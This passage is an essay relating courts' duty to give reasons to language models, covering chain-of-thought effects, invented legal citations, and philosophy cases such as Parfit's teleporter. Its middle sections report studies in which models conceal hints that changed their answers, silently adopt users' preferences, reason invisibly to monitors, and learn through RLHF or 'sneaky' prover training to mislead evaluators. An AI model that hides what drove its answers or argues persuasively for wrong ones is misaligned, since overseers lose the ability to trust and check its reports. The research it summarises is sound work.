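Suppose a model is deciding the Wyoming version of Parker's case, in which the accident happened in Kansas, and its first word is "Nebraska". It can then write a persuasive paragraph about where the two friends lived, but it cannot replace the word. If it first has to write that Wyoming applies the law of the place of the accident and that the accident happened in Kansas, it is much more likely to answer "Kansas".

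However, the instruction to give reasons is part of *q*, so it could affect the answer even if the reasons come later, just as a judge may take more care if he knows he will have to explain himself. A model that answers first may also go on to write that its answer was wrong and give another. And a reasoning model may write pages of text before its reply, so an answer at the top of the reply may not have come first. A developer who wants a model to give reasons first has to control everything it writes before the answer, not just the layout of the reply.

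Whether the reasons come before or after the answer should matter more for a model without a chain of thought than for a judge. The judges in Liu's motorcycle case who decided before writing their reasons could think for as long as they liked before choosing an award, while such a model, if it answers first, has only the computation that produces its next token. Writing the reasons first allows them to affect the answer but doesn't guarantee that they will, because the model may favour one answer from the start and write reasons that lead to it.

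### Where reasoning first helps

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an early study by Sprague and colleagues, first circulated in 2024, that analysed more than 100 papers and 20 datasets. They found that chain of thought brought large and consistent gains on mathematical and symbolic problems, but little or no gain on many other tasks. In several settings, models did about as well when they answered straight away.

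Parker's case is more like the first kind of problem. The model has to identify the court's rule, look up the fact that the rule refers to, and use that fact to identify the state. Each step depends on the one before, and a model that writes the steps down is less likely to skip one. The cases in which Katz and Zamir set law against justice are different, because a judge can't follow a series of steps to work out how much an injustice should count against a clear rule. If Sprague and colleagues' pattern also holds for legal decisions, we would expect giving reasons to help in Parker's case and to make little difference in the others.

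Chain of thought can also make answers worse. "Mind Your Step", a 2024 study discussed in the survey, tested models on tasks that people do worse when they think, like the ones that led Oldfather to worry about written opinions. Models that reasoned first did worse on tasks involving descriptions of faces, on learning an artificial grammar from examples, and on learning rules with exceptions. Results on other such tasks were mixed.

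The result about exceptions may matter for precedent, since lawyers also learn a rule from past cases, including cases where courts refused to apply it. But a court normally explains why it made an exception. If a model's examples come without explanations, it may go wrong by trying to state a tidy rule that the exceptions don't fit.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) cites further research on when extra reasoning does harm. Models got worse at planning when they reasoned for longer but had no way to check their plans. On questions where prior beliefs conflicted with sound reasoning, longer reasoning strengthened the bias toward those beliefs.

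These results come largely from older models. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason before answering, usually by rewarding correct final answers. But as the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states, such training doesn't ensure that anyone can check the reasoning, or that it affects the answer.

### Tasks that call for judgment

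*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports the kind of comparison that could help explain Katz and Zamir's result. It tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B decide whether to trust a source, with and without a chain of thought. All four had the same weakness in both conditions. They responded to whether a source used the language of sound methodology, but not to whether its numbers were valid.

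Two of the explanations for Katz and Zamir's result therefore don't apply here. The models still had an error to correct, and they weren't already reasoning without being asked, because the researchers had switched off their built-in reasoning. When asked, the models wrote out their reasoning, but this did not correct the error.

This suggests that a general instruction to reason may not make a model look for what it has missed. It doesn't prove that the reasons in Katz and Zamir's experiments had no effect on the decisions, because assessing a source is different from deciding a case. Lord, Lepper and Preston found that people remained biased when given a general instruction to be fair, but not when told to imagine the opposite result. Models might also do better with a specific instruction to check whether a source's numbers make sense.

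Irrelevant details can also sway models when they interpret legal texts. An American appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy and found the answer helpful, according to the University of Chicago Law School, although the point did not decide the case. But *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that changing the format of such a question could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and that the models' interpretations agreed only weakly or moderately with people's. The format of a question has no bearing on what a policy means, just as Ms Long's bribe had no bearing on self-defence, so a judge who uses a model this way should at least ask the question in several forms.

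Some models have given different answers to the same question. Posner and Saran describe a 2025 study in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of invented legal disputes. Even with the randomness setting at zero, some models were inconsistent on up to half of the questions. Katz and Zamir, by contrast, found that models varied much less than people. Both results can be true, because a model can be consistent when its instructions clearly favour one side and inconsistent when the arguments are evenly balanced, which is when a litigant would most want to know that the decision was not arbitrary.

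Researchers can't easily tell whether giving reasons improves answers to questions like these, because they have to use a substitute for the right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models' criminal sentences with the average sentence that judges chose. Every model came closer to the average than the judges did, which the researchers took as a sign of accuracy. But an average removes only the errors that differ from judge to judge. If most judges punish an unlikeable defendant too severely, the average is also too severe, and a model that matches it has the same bias.

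Asking experts which answer they prefer has a different weakness, because fluent writing may sway them. In a study that Posner and Saran cite, law professors preferred a model's answers to students' contract law questions over other professors' answers. Experts can spot many mistakes, so this preference is some evidence that the model's answers were good, but it may also reflect how well they were written. Katz proposes assessing AI decisions by their accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. Persuasiveness is useful in a court that needs the public to accept its rulings, but a requirement that raised only that score would not have improved the reasoning.

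### Models that argue against each other

A model that decides a question alone has no losing side whose arguments it must answer. Researchers can supply one through debate, in which models argue for opposite conclusions and a person or another model decides between them.

Posner and Saran summarise a study in which Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the facts of real cases, along with arguments that a model had written for the plaintiff and for the defendant. GPT-4o predicted the outcomes accurately, and did so more accurately when the researchers added an assistant model trained to assess how reliable each argument was.

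This procedure resembles Liu's self-defence experiment, in which judges wrote reasons for both verdicts before choosing one. GPT-4o also saw both cases before it answered, which is the right order. The assistant helped, which suggests that hearing both sides is not enough without some way to tell which arguments are sound.

Chen and colleagues measured success by what the courts had decided. A model that predicts a court's decision may have to reproduce the court's mistakes, so a good score does not show that debate leads to better decisions. Predicting a decision and making one can also produce different results. Katz and Zamir found that models were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what judges would do than when asked to decide the case themselves.

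Debate between models also lacks some advantages of a dispute in court, where the losing party has something at stake and often knows facts that the judge does not. Two copies of one model have the same training, so both may miss the same objections. The four models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* ignored whether numbers were valid, and a debater with that weakness is unlikely to attack its opponent's numbers. A developer could use models from different companies, but those four models came from two developers and all had the weakness.

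Linna and Linna consider a related arrangement in which several models divide up a case. One might decide which court has jurisdiction, another which country's law applies, and a third might review their work. They point out that the result still depends on each model's ability to interpret ambiguous law. They think such techniques can solve some narrow problems but not the larger ones, especially in tasks that require discretion and reasons that others can examine.

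A debate leaves a record that developers can check the final decision against. They could require the deciding model to answer the strongest argument for the losing side, then have a separate model check whether it did. As Daly observed of tribunals, it is easier to tell whether a decision responds to a point than whether the response is adequate. This check would catch a decision that skipped an argument, as the tribunal's did in Mason's case, but not one that answered it badly.

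### Citations to cases that do not exist

A model can follow a precedent only if the precedent exists and the model describes it correctly. Dahl and colleagues asked four models direct questions about randomly chosen American federal cases. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as whether a case was real or who wrote the majority opinion, to harder ones, such as what the court had held or how one case related to another. False answers made up 58 per cent of ChatGPT 4's responses and 88 per cent of Llama 2's. The models did better on newer and more prominent cases.

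The models also tended to accept false assumptions in a question, and were poor at judging how certain they should be. In one well-known example, ChatGPT invented a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in the case that recognised same-sex marriage, although she had voted with the majority.

These percentages are out of date because all four models are obsolete. They also come from questions about obscure cases that the models answered from memory, so the 58 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many citations in a typical legal document were false.

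Later models have improved. Linklaters' *UK – The LinksAI English law benchmark*, a test run by the international law firm, found in October 2023 that models were often wrong and sometimes made up citations. The best scored 4.4 out of 10. When the firm repeated the test in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 6.0, partly because their citations were more accurate. Linklaters still advised against using the models for English legal advice without expert supervision.

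False citations still reach the courts. *Attorney Discipline* (2026), in the legal technology newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, reported in February that a Wisconsin judge had sanctioned a county's district attorney over filings with fictitious citations. In his April lecture, Posner said that courts were receiving more filings with invented citations. Lawyers are also using models more, so the increase does not show that models have become less reliable. These incidents cannot give a current error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly.

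The risk also depends on whether a model works from memory or from documents. In the accident experiment, the materials included the full text of every case and statute the parties cited, and Posner and Saran found no invented material in GPT-5's answers. A court or developer can reduce invented cases by giving the model the relevant decisions and forbidding it to cite anything else.

A language model can misdescribe an opinion even when it has the full text. Dahl and colleagues treat a summary that contradicts the opinion as a separate kind of error. Searching for the case name will not reveal the error, because the case is real. Someone has to read the opinion and compare it with the summary, which takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

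## Whether a model's stated reasons explain its answer or only persuade

Readers can't check a model's explanation of its answer against a document, the way they can check its summary of a case against the opinion. Researchers therefore test these explanations indirectly, by changing something that should not matter, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking the stated reasons for any mention of that influence. Spamann and Klöhn tested federal judges in much the same way. Models are easier to test this way than judges because a researcher can ask the same model the same question twice without it remembering the first attempt.

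### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave models a multiple-choice question after several solved examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave other reasons for the choice and did not mention the pattern. The biases that Turpin and colleagues tested reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in a question while using the hint to answer it.

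*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Suppose a model answers B to a physics question. The researcher picks one of the wrong options at random, say D, and asks again, adding that a Stanford physics professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint has probably influenced it. Another model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the professor. A chain of thought that presents D as the result of a calculation and doesn't mention the professor counts as unfaithful.

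Young put 498 questions to each model with each of five written hints, which makes 29,880 hinted questions. In 10,276 cases, about a third, the model switched to the hinted answer. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases, so the faithfulness rate was

7,161 ÷ 10,276 = 69.7 per cent.

In the other 3,115 cases, about one hinted question in ten, the answer changed and the reasoning did not acknowledge why.

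The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models. Models acknowledged the hint least often (35.5 per cent) when it was a statement that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and most often (79.4 per cent) when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

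These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. For the professor hint, the judging model found that 53.9 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged relying on it. A second method, which began by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes", gave 97.3 per cent. Nearly all the chains of thought seem to have mentioned the professor, but many probably presented the answer as an independent conclusion.

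Young took the types of hint from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. In that study, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent. But his hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the studies, so the higher figure is not evidence that models are improving.

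Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Training a model to reason before it answers therefore seems to make its explanations more faithful, though they are still far from complete.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even when it leaves out a hint. A student who hears that the answer is D may look for a proof, find a valid one and believe D because of it. The proof then explains the belief, even though the student would not have looked for it without the tip. This defence is weaker for Young's results because the hinted answers were wrong (apart from any errors in the answer key), so there was no valid argument for them.

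Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. If it supports the two answers with different kinds of reasoning, it is probably finding arguments for "yes" rather than comparing the rivers. Reasoning models were generally more faithful on these questions too, but not entirely faithful.

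### Altering the written reasoning

A hint test checks for a cause that the reasoning leaves out. Researchers can also test whether the written reasoning affects the answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut Claude models' chains of thought short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed.

Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that 6 times 7 is 42, then answers 42. A researcher changes the written 42 to 48 and has the model continue from there. If the model answers 48, the written step helped produce the answer. If it still answers 42, the step probably had little effect, although a model that corrected the mistake would also answer 42. Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of the written reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

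One reason may be that models settle on an answer early. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes a study by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who measured models' internal activity as they reasoned and found that they often committed to an answer and then kept writing. Such a model is like a judge who decides a case before working out the reasons, and this can happen even when the model writes its reasons before its answer.

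Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the reasons models give for rejecting an alternative. In one example, a small Llama model was given short profiles of six films and asked which of two had the director who died later. It picked one and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence giving a year of death, and the model switched to that film. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice, so in this case the stated reason did affect the decision.

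Rastogi ran three versions of the experiment with six small models. In one version, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did, but in the other two the difference could have been due to chance. His strongest finding was that even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when he added it to the film the model had named than to a film it had not mentioned. Some of the switches may therefore have had little to do with the content of the new sentence.

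*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning behind changed and unchanged answers. GPT-4o's reasoning was clearly different when its answer changed. The study detected no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Llama model, so a reader could not have told from their reasoning what changed the answer.

Some of a model's reasoning never appears in its text. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as their underlying ability to predict text improves. A chain of thought can therefore be accurate in what it includes but omit much of the model's reasoning.

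### Answers that match the user's opinions

Most of these tests use questions with known answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions of opinion, including political and ethical ones, and gave the models information about the user's views. In one scenario, a county board had to vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model either read the user's preference in a plain summary or had to infer it from raw material, such as emails and browsing history.

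The researchers then checked whether the answer took the user's side and whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to adapt to the user. Merely mentioning the user's view did not count. Let *F* be the share of answers that take the user's side, and *V* the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. The share that takes the user's side silently is

*F* × (1 − *V*).

For example, if *F* is 50 per cent and *V* is 60 per cent, a fifth of all answers agree with the user with no record of a decision to do so.

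*F* ranged from 43 to 58 per cent across conditions. For all 15 models, *V* was lower when the model had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. The difference remained in the 11 models for which the researchers could compare preferences that were about equally clear.

Some of the silent agreement is probably coincidence. Each scenario had a version for each side, so a model that ignored the user and always argued for the same side would have agreed with the user half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model was noncommittal when it knew nothing about the user. But if models adapted less often to preferences they had to infer, coincidence could still explain part of the gap between stated and inferred preferences.

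The researchers also tried an instruction that resembles a duty to give reasons. They told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to state how each source had shaped the answer. With this instruction, silent agreement became less common in some models and more common in others.

### The chain of thought and the finished justification

A judicial opinion is more like a model's reply to the user than its chain of thought, because a judge writes it for the parties, the public and the appeal court. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young compared replies with chains of thought by searching both for words related to a hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

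| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |

In two thirds of the cases, the reply contained no sign of the hint. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme model. None of its 819 replies contained a relevant word, although 93 per cent of its chains of thought did. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its reply in only about a fifth of its cases.

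The word search was crude because it looked for words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which a long chain of thought may contain for other reasons. The models also had instructions to select one option, not to list every influence, so a short reply that left out the hint was not necessarily misleading. Still, a justification that omits an influence recorded in the chain of thought gives the reader a worse account of the decision than the chain of thought does.

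A chain of thought can be informative without being fully faithful, as Sydney Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025. A judge's notes, even if incomplete, might likewise reveal a doubt that the opinion omits. A developer who wants to know whether a duty to give reasons has changed a model's thinking should therefore read the chain of thought as well as the reply. The reply may improve simply because the model has learned what a good justification looks like.

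### Rewarding reasons that readers approve

Developers train a model partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that score well. This rewards correct answers only as far as the raters can recognise them.

Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *c* the share of correct answers that raters accept, and *w* the share of wrong answers that they accept. The approval rate is

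*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters accept 80 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, or 60 per cent overall. If the model learns to defend its wrong answers more persuasively, so that raters accept 65 per cent of them, overall approval rises to 72.5 per cent even though still only half the answers are correct.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that this can happen in practice. They trained small models, now long out of date, on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program. Computing and engineering students had ten minutes to check it and could run it on their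 own test cases.

Training raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The trained model learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. Evaluators also became more confident in wrong answers.

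The programming result depended partly on a weak reward. Wen and colleagues' evaluators usually tried only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest ones. Better tests would probably have produced better programs. But the reward was reasonably close to how the evaluators checked programs, and a developer who relies on hurried readers is also using a weak reward.

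Chua and Evans later found evidence that training with reward models, which score a model's answers, also makes responses less faithful. They suggested that this may explain why models without reasoning training mention cues so rarely. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that rewarding correct final answers made chains of thought somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

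The legal test for adequate reasons would also be a poor training reward, because a model could pass it with explanations that readers can follow, even if its conclusions were wrong.

### Rewarding reasons that a weaker checker can verify

A developer can instead reward answers that are both correct and easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judged whether each solution was correct.

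The researchers rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, which made it harder to fool, and repeated the process. As training went on, people with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the sneaky prover had learned to mislead people too.

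The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss the researchers called a "legibility tax". But training only for correctness made solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when checking them.

Unlike the models in Wen and colleagues' study, the helpful prover could not earn a reward by defending a wrong answer well. This protection required problems with known answers, because the reward depended on whether the solution was correct.

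More recent methods reward a closer connection between the reasoning and the answer. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for chains of thought that, roughly, make the model's answer easier to predict. The method does not require known answers. It made chains of thought more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning the researchers had not deliberately made worse first. But a clear argument for a wrong answer also helps a reader predict that answer, so a model could do well on this measure without becoming more accurate.

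*CRoS* (2026) reports a training reward that improved both accuracy and faithfulness, which suggests that checkable reasons do not always make a model less accurate. Its examples also show that a model can be more faithful without being more accurate. In a problem about a number sequence, seven models trained in different ways all switched from the correct answer, 1, to a hinted answer, 0, though the model trained with the new reward acknowledged the hint more openly than the others. A reader could see why not to trust its answer but would still have to find the correct one elsewhere.

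### Judging the argument on its merits

If a model's argument is sound, it may not matter whether the argument produced the answer. Wasserstrom made the same point about judges with his example of the chemist's dream. A stated reason can also be accurate but weak, as when a model chooses D because a professor chose it and gives that as its reason.

This reply works when the page contains everything the conclusion depends on and the reader has the time and skill to check it. In an early trial of Rastogi's experiment, about 32 per cent of the models' specific complaints about a profile were false, because the profile contained the fact that the model described as missing. Anyone could catch these mistakes by rereading the short profile, regardless of how the model had made its choice.

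Checking an argument works less well when the argument depends on a selection of evidence. The evaluators in the reading task had the whole passage in front of them, but three minutes was not long enough to find everything the model's argument had left out. They could have confirmed that a quotation was accurate and still accepted a wrong answer that another part of the passage contradicted. A reader who can't repeat the search has to trust that the model was looking for the truth, rather than for support for a hint or the user's opinion.

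A similar problem arises when an argument weighs considerations against each other. A reader may agree that each consideration is relevant but be unable to tell whether the model weighted them correctly. If the model would have weighted them differently for a user with different politics, the reader has less reason to defer to its judgment. The reader can't detect this from the argument alone, but can test for it by asking the question again while stating the opposite preference.

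Faithfulness also matters for predicting a model's next answer. Lawyers can hold later judges to a published reason, whatever the motives of the judge who wrote it, but a model normally starts a new conversation without its earlier answers. If a stated reason did not produce the first answer, we have little basis for expecting it to guide the next one, unless someone presents that reason again and asks the model either to follow it or to explain why it does not apply.

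## Applying the requirement to philosophical claims

The parts of a court's duty to give reasons have rough equivalents in philosophy. A model can write its reasons before it settles on an answer, and it can respond to the strongest published objections as a court responds to the losing party's arguments. Considered judgments about particular cases can serve as precedents, and so can the model's own earlier answers and reasons if the developer shows them to it. These precedents aren't binding, so the model may reject any of them if it explains why. The developer can also publish the answers with their reasons so that critics can look for mistakes.

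Someone other than the answering model should choose the objections, just as the losing side rather than the judge chooses what to argue. As in *Ruiz Torija*, the model needs to answer only the objections that would change the conclusion if they were correct.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophy's version of fit is reflective equilibrium, the method to which Sherwin compared a judge's search through earlier cases. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described it for logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He argued that a good rule of inference must agree with the particular inferences we accept, and that a good inference is one that follows the rules we accept. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we cannot accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circularity was harmless.

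John Rawls named the method "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and applied it to ethics. He started from considered judgments, which people make calmly, with enough information and nothing to gain. One of his examples is the judgment that racial discrimination is unjust. A person looks for principles that account for such judgments, then revises the principles or the judgments until they agree. In what Rawls later called wide reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and so has to deal with objections as well as cases.

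Unlike a trial judge, who must follow binding precedent, a philosopher can discard any judgment. When a principle conflicts with a verdict, the philosopher therefore knows that something must change but not what. People who start from different judgments may each reach equilibrium and still disagree, like the two countries that ranked warning signs and hidden dangers in opposite orders. Critics such as Richard Brandt and Peter Singer also objected that considered judgments may be prejudices, which can be false even when they are consistent.

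### Does Anna survive?

Suppose a machine scans every detail of Anna's body, destroys it and immediately builds an exact copy somewhere else out of new matter. The copy remembers Anna's life and has her character. The British philosopher Derek Parfit made a case like this famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A system asked whether Anna survives might give a bare answer:

> Yes, Anna survives.

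If an AI has to give a reason for claiming that a copy of Anna is Anna, the obvious one is that the copy has all her memories and her character. As Schauer pointed out, a reason is more general than the decision it supports. This one implies that anybody with all of Anna's memories and character is Anna.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams raised the best-known objection to principles of this kind in the 1950s. If the machine destroys Anna's body and builds two copies, one in Paris and one in Rome, the reason applies equally to both. But if each copy were the same person as Anna, they would be the same person as each other, and they are two people, since one can be asleep while the other eats breakfast. So the principle is false as stated, and the system must change either the principle or the answer.

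It could say that a copy is Anna only if nobody else has an equal or better claim to be her. Robert Nozick later defended a theory along these lines. But then whether Anna survives in Paris depends on whether a machine in Rome was working, and Williams thought identity could not depend on something like that. Parfit concluded instead that identity is not what matters. On his view, Anna has reason to care about whether her mental life continues, and with two copies it continues twice.

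The system also has to consider its earlier verdicts. Suppose a user once asked it about a machine that scans Anna and builds a copy without harming her, and it answered that the copy is somebody else. In Horty's reason model, one factor favoured the view that the copy was Anna: it had her memories and character. Its new body counted against that view, as did the existence of a rival, meaning someone with at least as good a claim to be Anna. Now suppose the machine destroys the original and builds one copy, which has a new body but no rival. Whether the system can say that this copy is Anna depends on the reason it gave for its earlier answer.

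| Reason given for the earlier verdict | What the reason ranks above memories and character | Can the system now say that Anna survives? |
|---|---|---|
| The copy has a new body | A new body | Only if it withdraws the earlier reason |
| The copy has a rival | A rival | Yes |
| The copy has a new body and a rival | A new body and a rival together | Yes |

All three reasons imply that neither the copy in Paris nor the copy in Rome is Anna, because each has a new body and a rival. A system that says Anna survives as a single copy must therefore accept that making a second copy would end her life. Parfit challenged this kind of result by asking how a double success could be a failure.

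A justified answer might then read:

> Anna survives if the machine makes only one copy, because her memories and character continue in that copy and nobody else has an equal claim to be her. If there were two copies, neither would be Anna, because they cannot both be her and nothing favours one over the other. Whether she survives in Paris could therefore depend on whether a machine in Rome makes a second copy. That is strange, but less so than the idea that she dies when someone wakes up with her whole mental life. The earlier verdict about copying an unharmed person stands, because the unharmed person had a better claim than the copy. If that verdict had depended on the copy's having a new body, we would have to either conclude that Anna does not survive here or reject that reason.

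### Which steps can change the answer

The system changed its answer from an unqualified yes to a conditional one because of the two-copy objection. Its earlier verdict could have forced a larger change. If it had said that the unharmed Anna's copy was somebody else because the copy had a new body, it could not have said yes this time without retracting that reason.

Other material would make the answer longer without testing it, because a step can change the answer only if its result could have contradicted that answer. The system could mention that philosophers have argued about personal identity since John Locke, or call Williams's objection serious before answering it. It could also observe that its principle correctly implies that Anna survives a night's sleep, but the opposite view implies this too, since a sleeper keeps both her body and her memories.

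The weakest sentence in the justified answer is about what is "harder to believe". A system defending the opposite conclusion could write that death is sad but not puzzling, and that it is absurd for a machine in Rome to determine whether someone in Paris is Anna. Both sentences read well but express opposite intuitions, and neither the objection nor the earlier verdict helps us choose between them. Dworkin's Hercules has the same problem when two principles both fit past decisions.

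Checking for contradictions can also miss a problem that reflective equilibrium would expose. Suppose the system's verdict is that a patient who permanently loses all her memories survives because her body is still alive. This doesn't imply that survival requires keeping the same body, so it is formally consistent with the verdict that Anna survives as a copy with her memories in a new body. But the system treats the body as enough in one case and memories as enough in the other, without a principle that explains the difference. If a surgeon exchanged Anna's memories with Ben's, these verdicts would not settle which of the two resulting people was Anna. A developer should therefore both check that no two verdicts conflict and ask the system to state a principle that covers them all.

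### How stable philosophers' verdicts are

A principle that fits unreliable verdicts is not worth much. Psychologists showed that irrelevant details could sway ordinary people's verdicts on philosophical cases. Some philosophers replied that trained experts would do better, an argument known as the expertise defence. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, describes how the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this defence.

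In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. They used pairs of dilemmas, including two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, you can save them by switching the boxcar to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you have to push someone off a footbridge into its path. Participants were more likely to judge the two versions morally equivalent if they read the footbridge version first.

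The order also influenced which general principles philosophers then endorsed. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a side effect of saving others can be better than killing someone as the means of saving them. Another concerned moral luck, for example whether a drunk driver who kills somebody is more to blame than one who gets home safely. Order affected non-philosophers' endorsement of a principle distinguishing harmful acts from omissions, but not philosophers'. The researchers later called the evidence about principles tentative.

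*Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015) describes an attempt to remove the effect. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before each answer and were told to consider arguments for and against the view that first attracted them, and how they would respond to variants of the case or other descriptions of it.

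The delay and the instructions did not reduce the order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that neither reduced the effects of wording either. They tested wording with a choice between two ways of fighting a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many would be saved, and others read how many would die. Philosophers who reported expertise on these issues, or a stable opinion about them, were as susceptible as the rest.

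The 2015 experiment does not show that a full duty to give reasons would fail with philosophers, because fifteen seconds is a short time and nobody had to write out reasons or answer an opponent. In Liu's self-defence case, a one-minute pause seemed to reduce the influence of the bribe. But the 2015 instructions did ask people to consider the other side, and this did not help, although it had helped the students who read about the death penalty.

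A wish to be consistent may even cause some of the order effect. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley may feel bound to condemn diverting it with a switch too, while approving of the switch does little to make the push seem acceptable. If so, the first verdict acts as a precedent, even though the order of the cases is accidental.

This matters for a system that treats its own answers as precedents, because users will ask about cases in no particular order. The system may settle on one principle if the first case is the unharmed Anna, and on another if it is the patient who lost her memory. A developer could ask about the cases in several orders and use only the verdicts that stay the same. The developer should also vary the wording, since "destroyed and copied" sounds more like death than "sent to Paris".

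Training in philosophy may help philosophers handle arguments more than it helps them judge cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Even this benefit has limits. In a study excerpted in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, professional philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing a word's associations when those associations did not fit the context, but they were no less prone to a related bias that this skill should have protected them from.

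### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

If people judge arguments more reliably than conclusions, researchers can use arguments to test models. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. The dataset contains short texts defending positions on subjects such as ethics, the philosophy of mind and decision theory, along with critiques of each text. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target was to the position, how successfully it attacked that target, whether its claims were correct, and how good it was overall.

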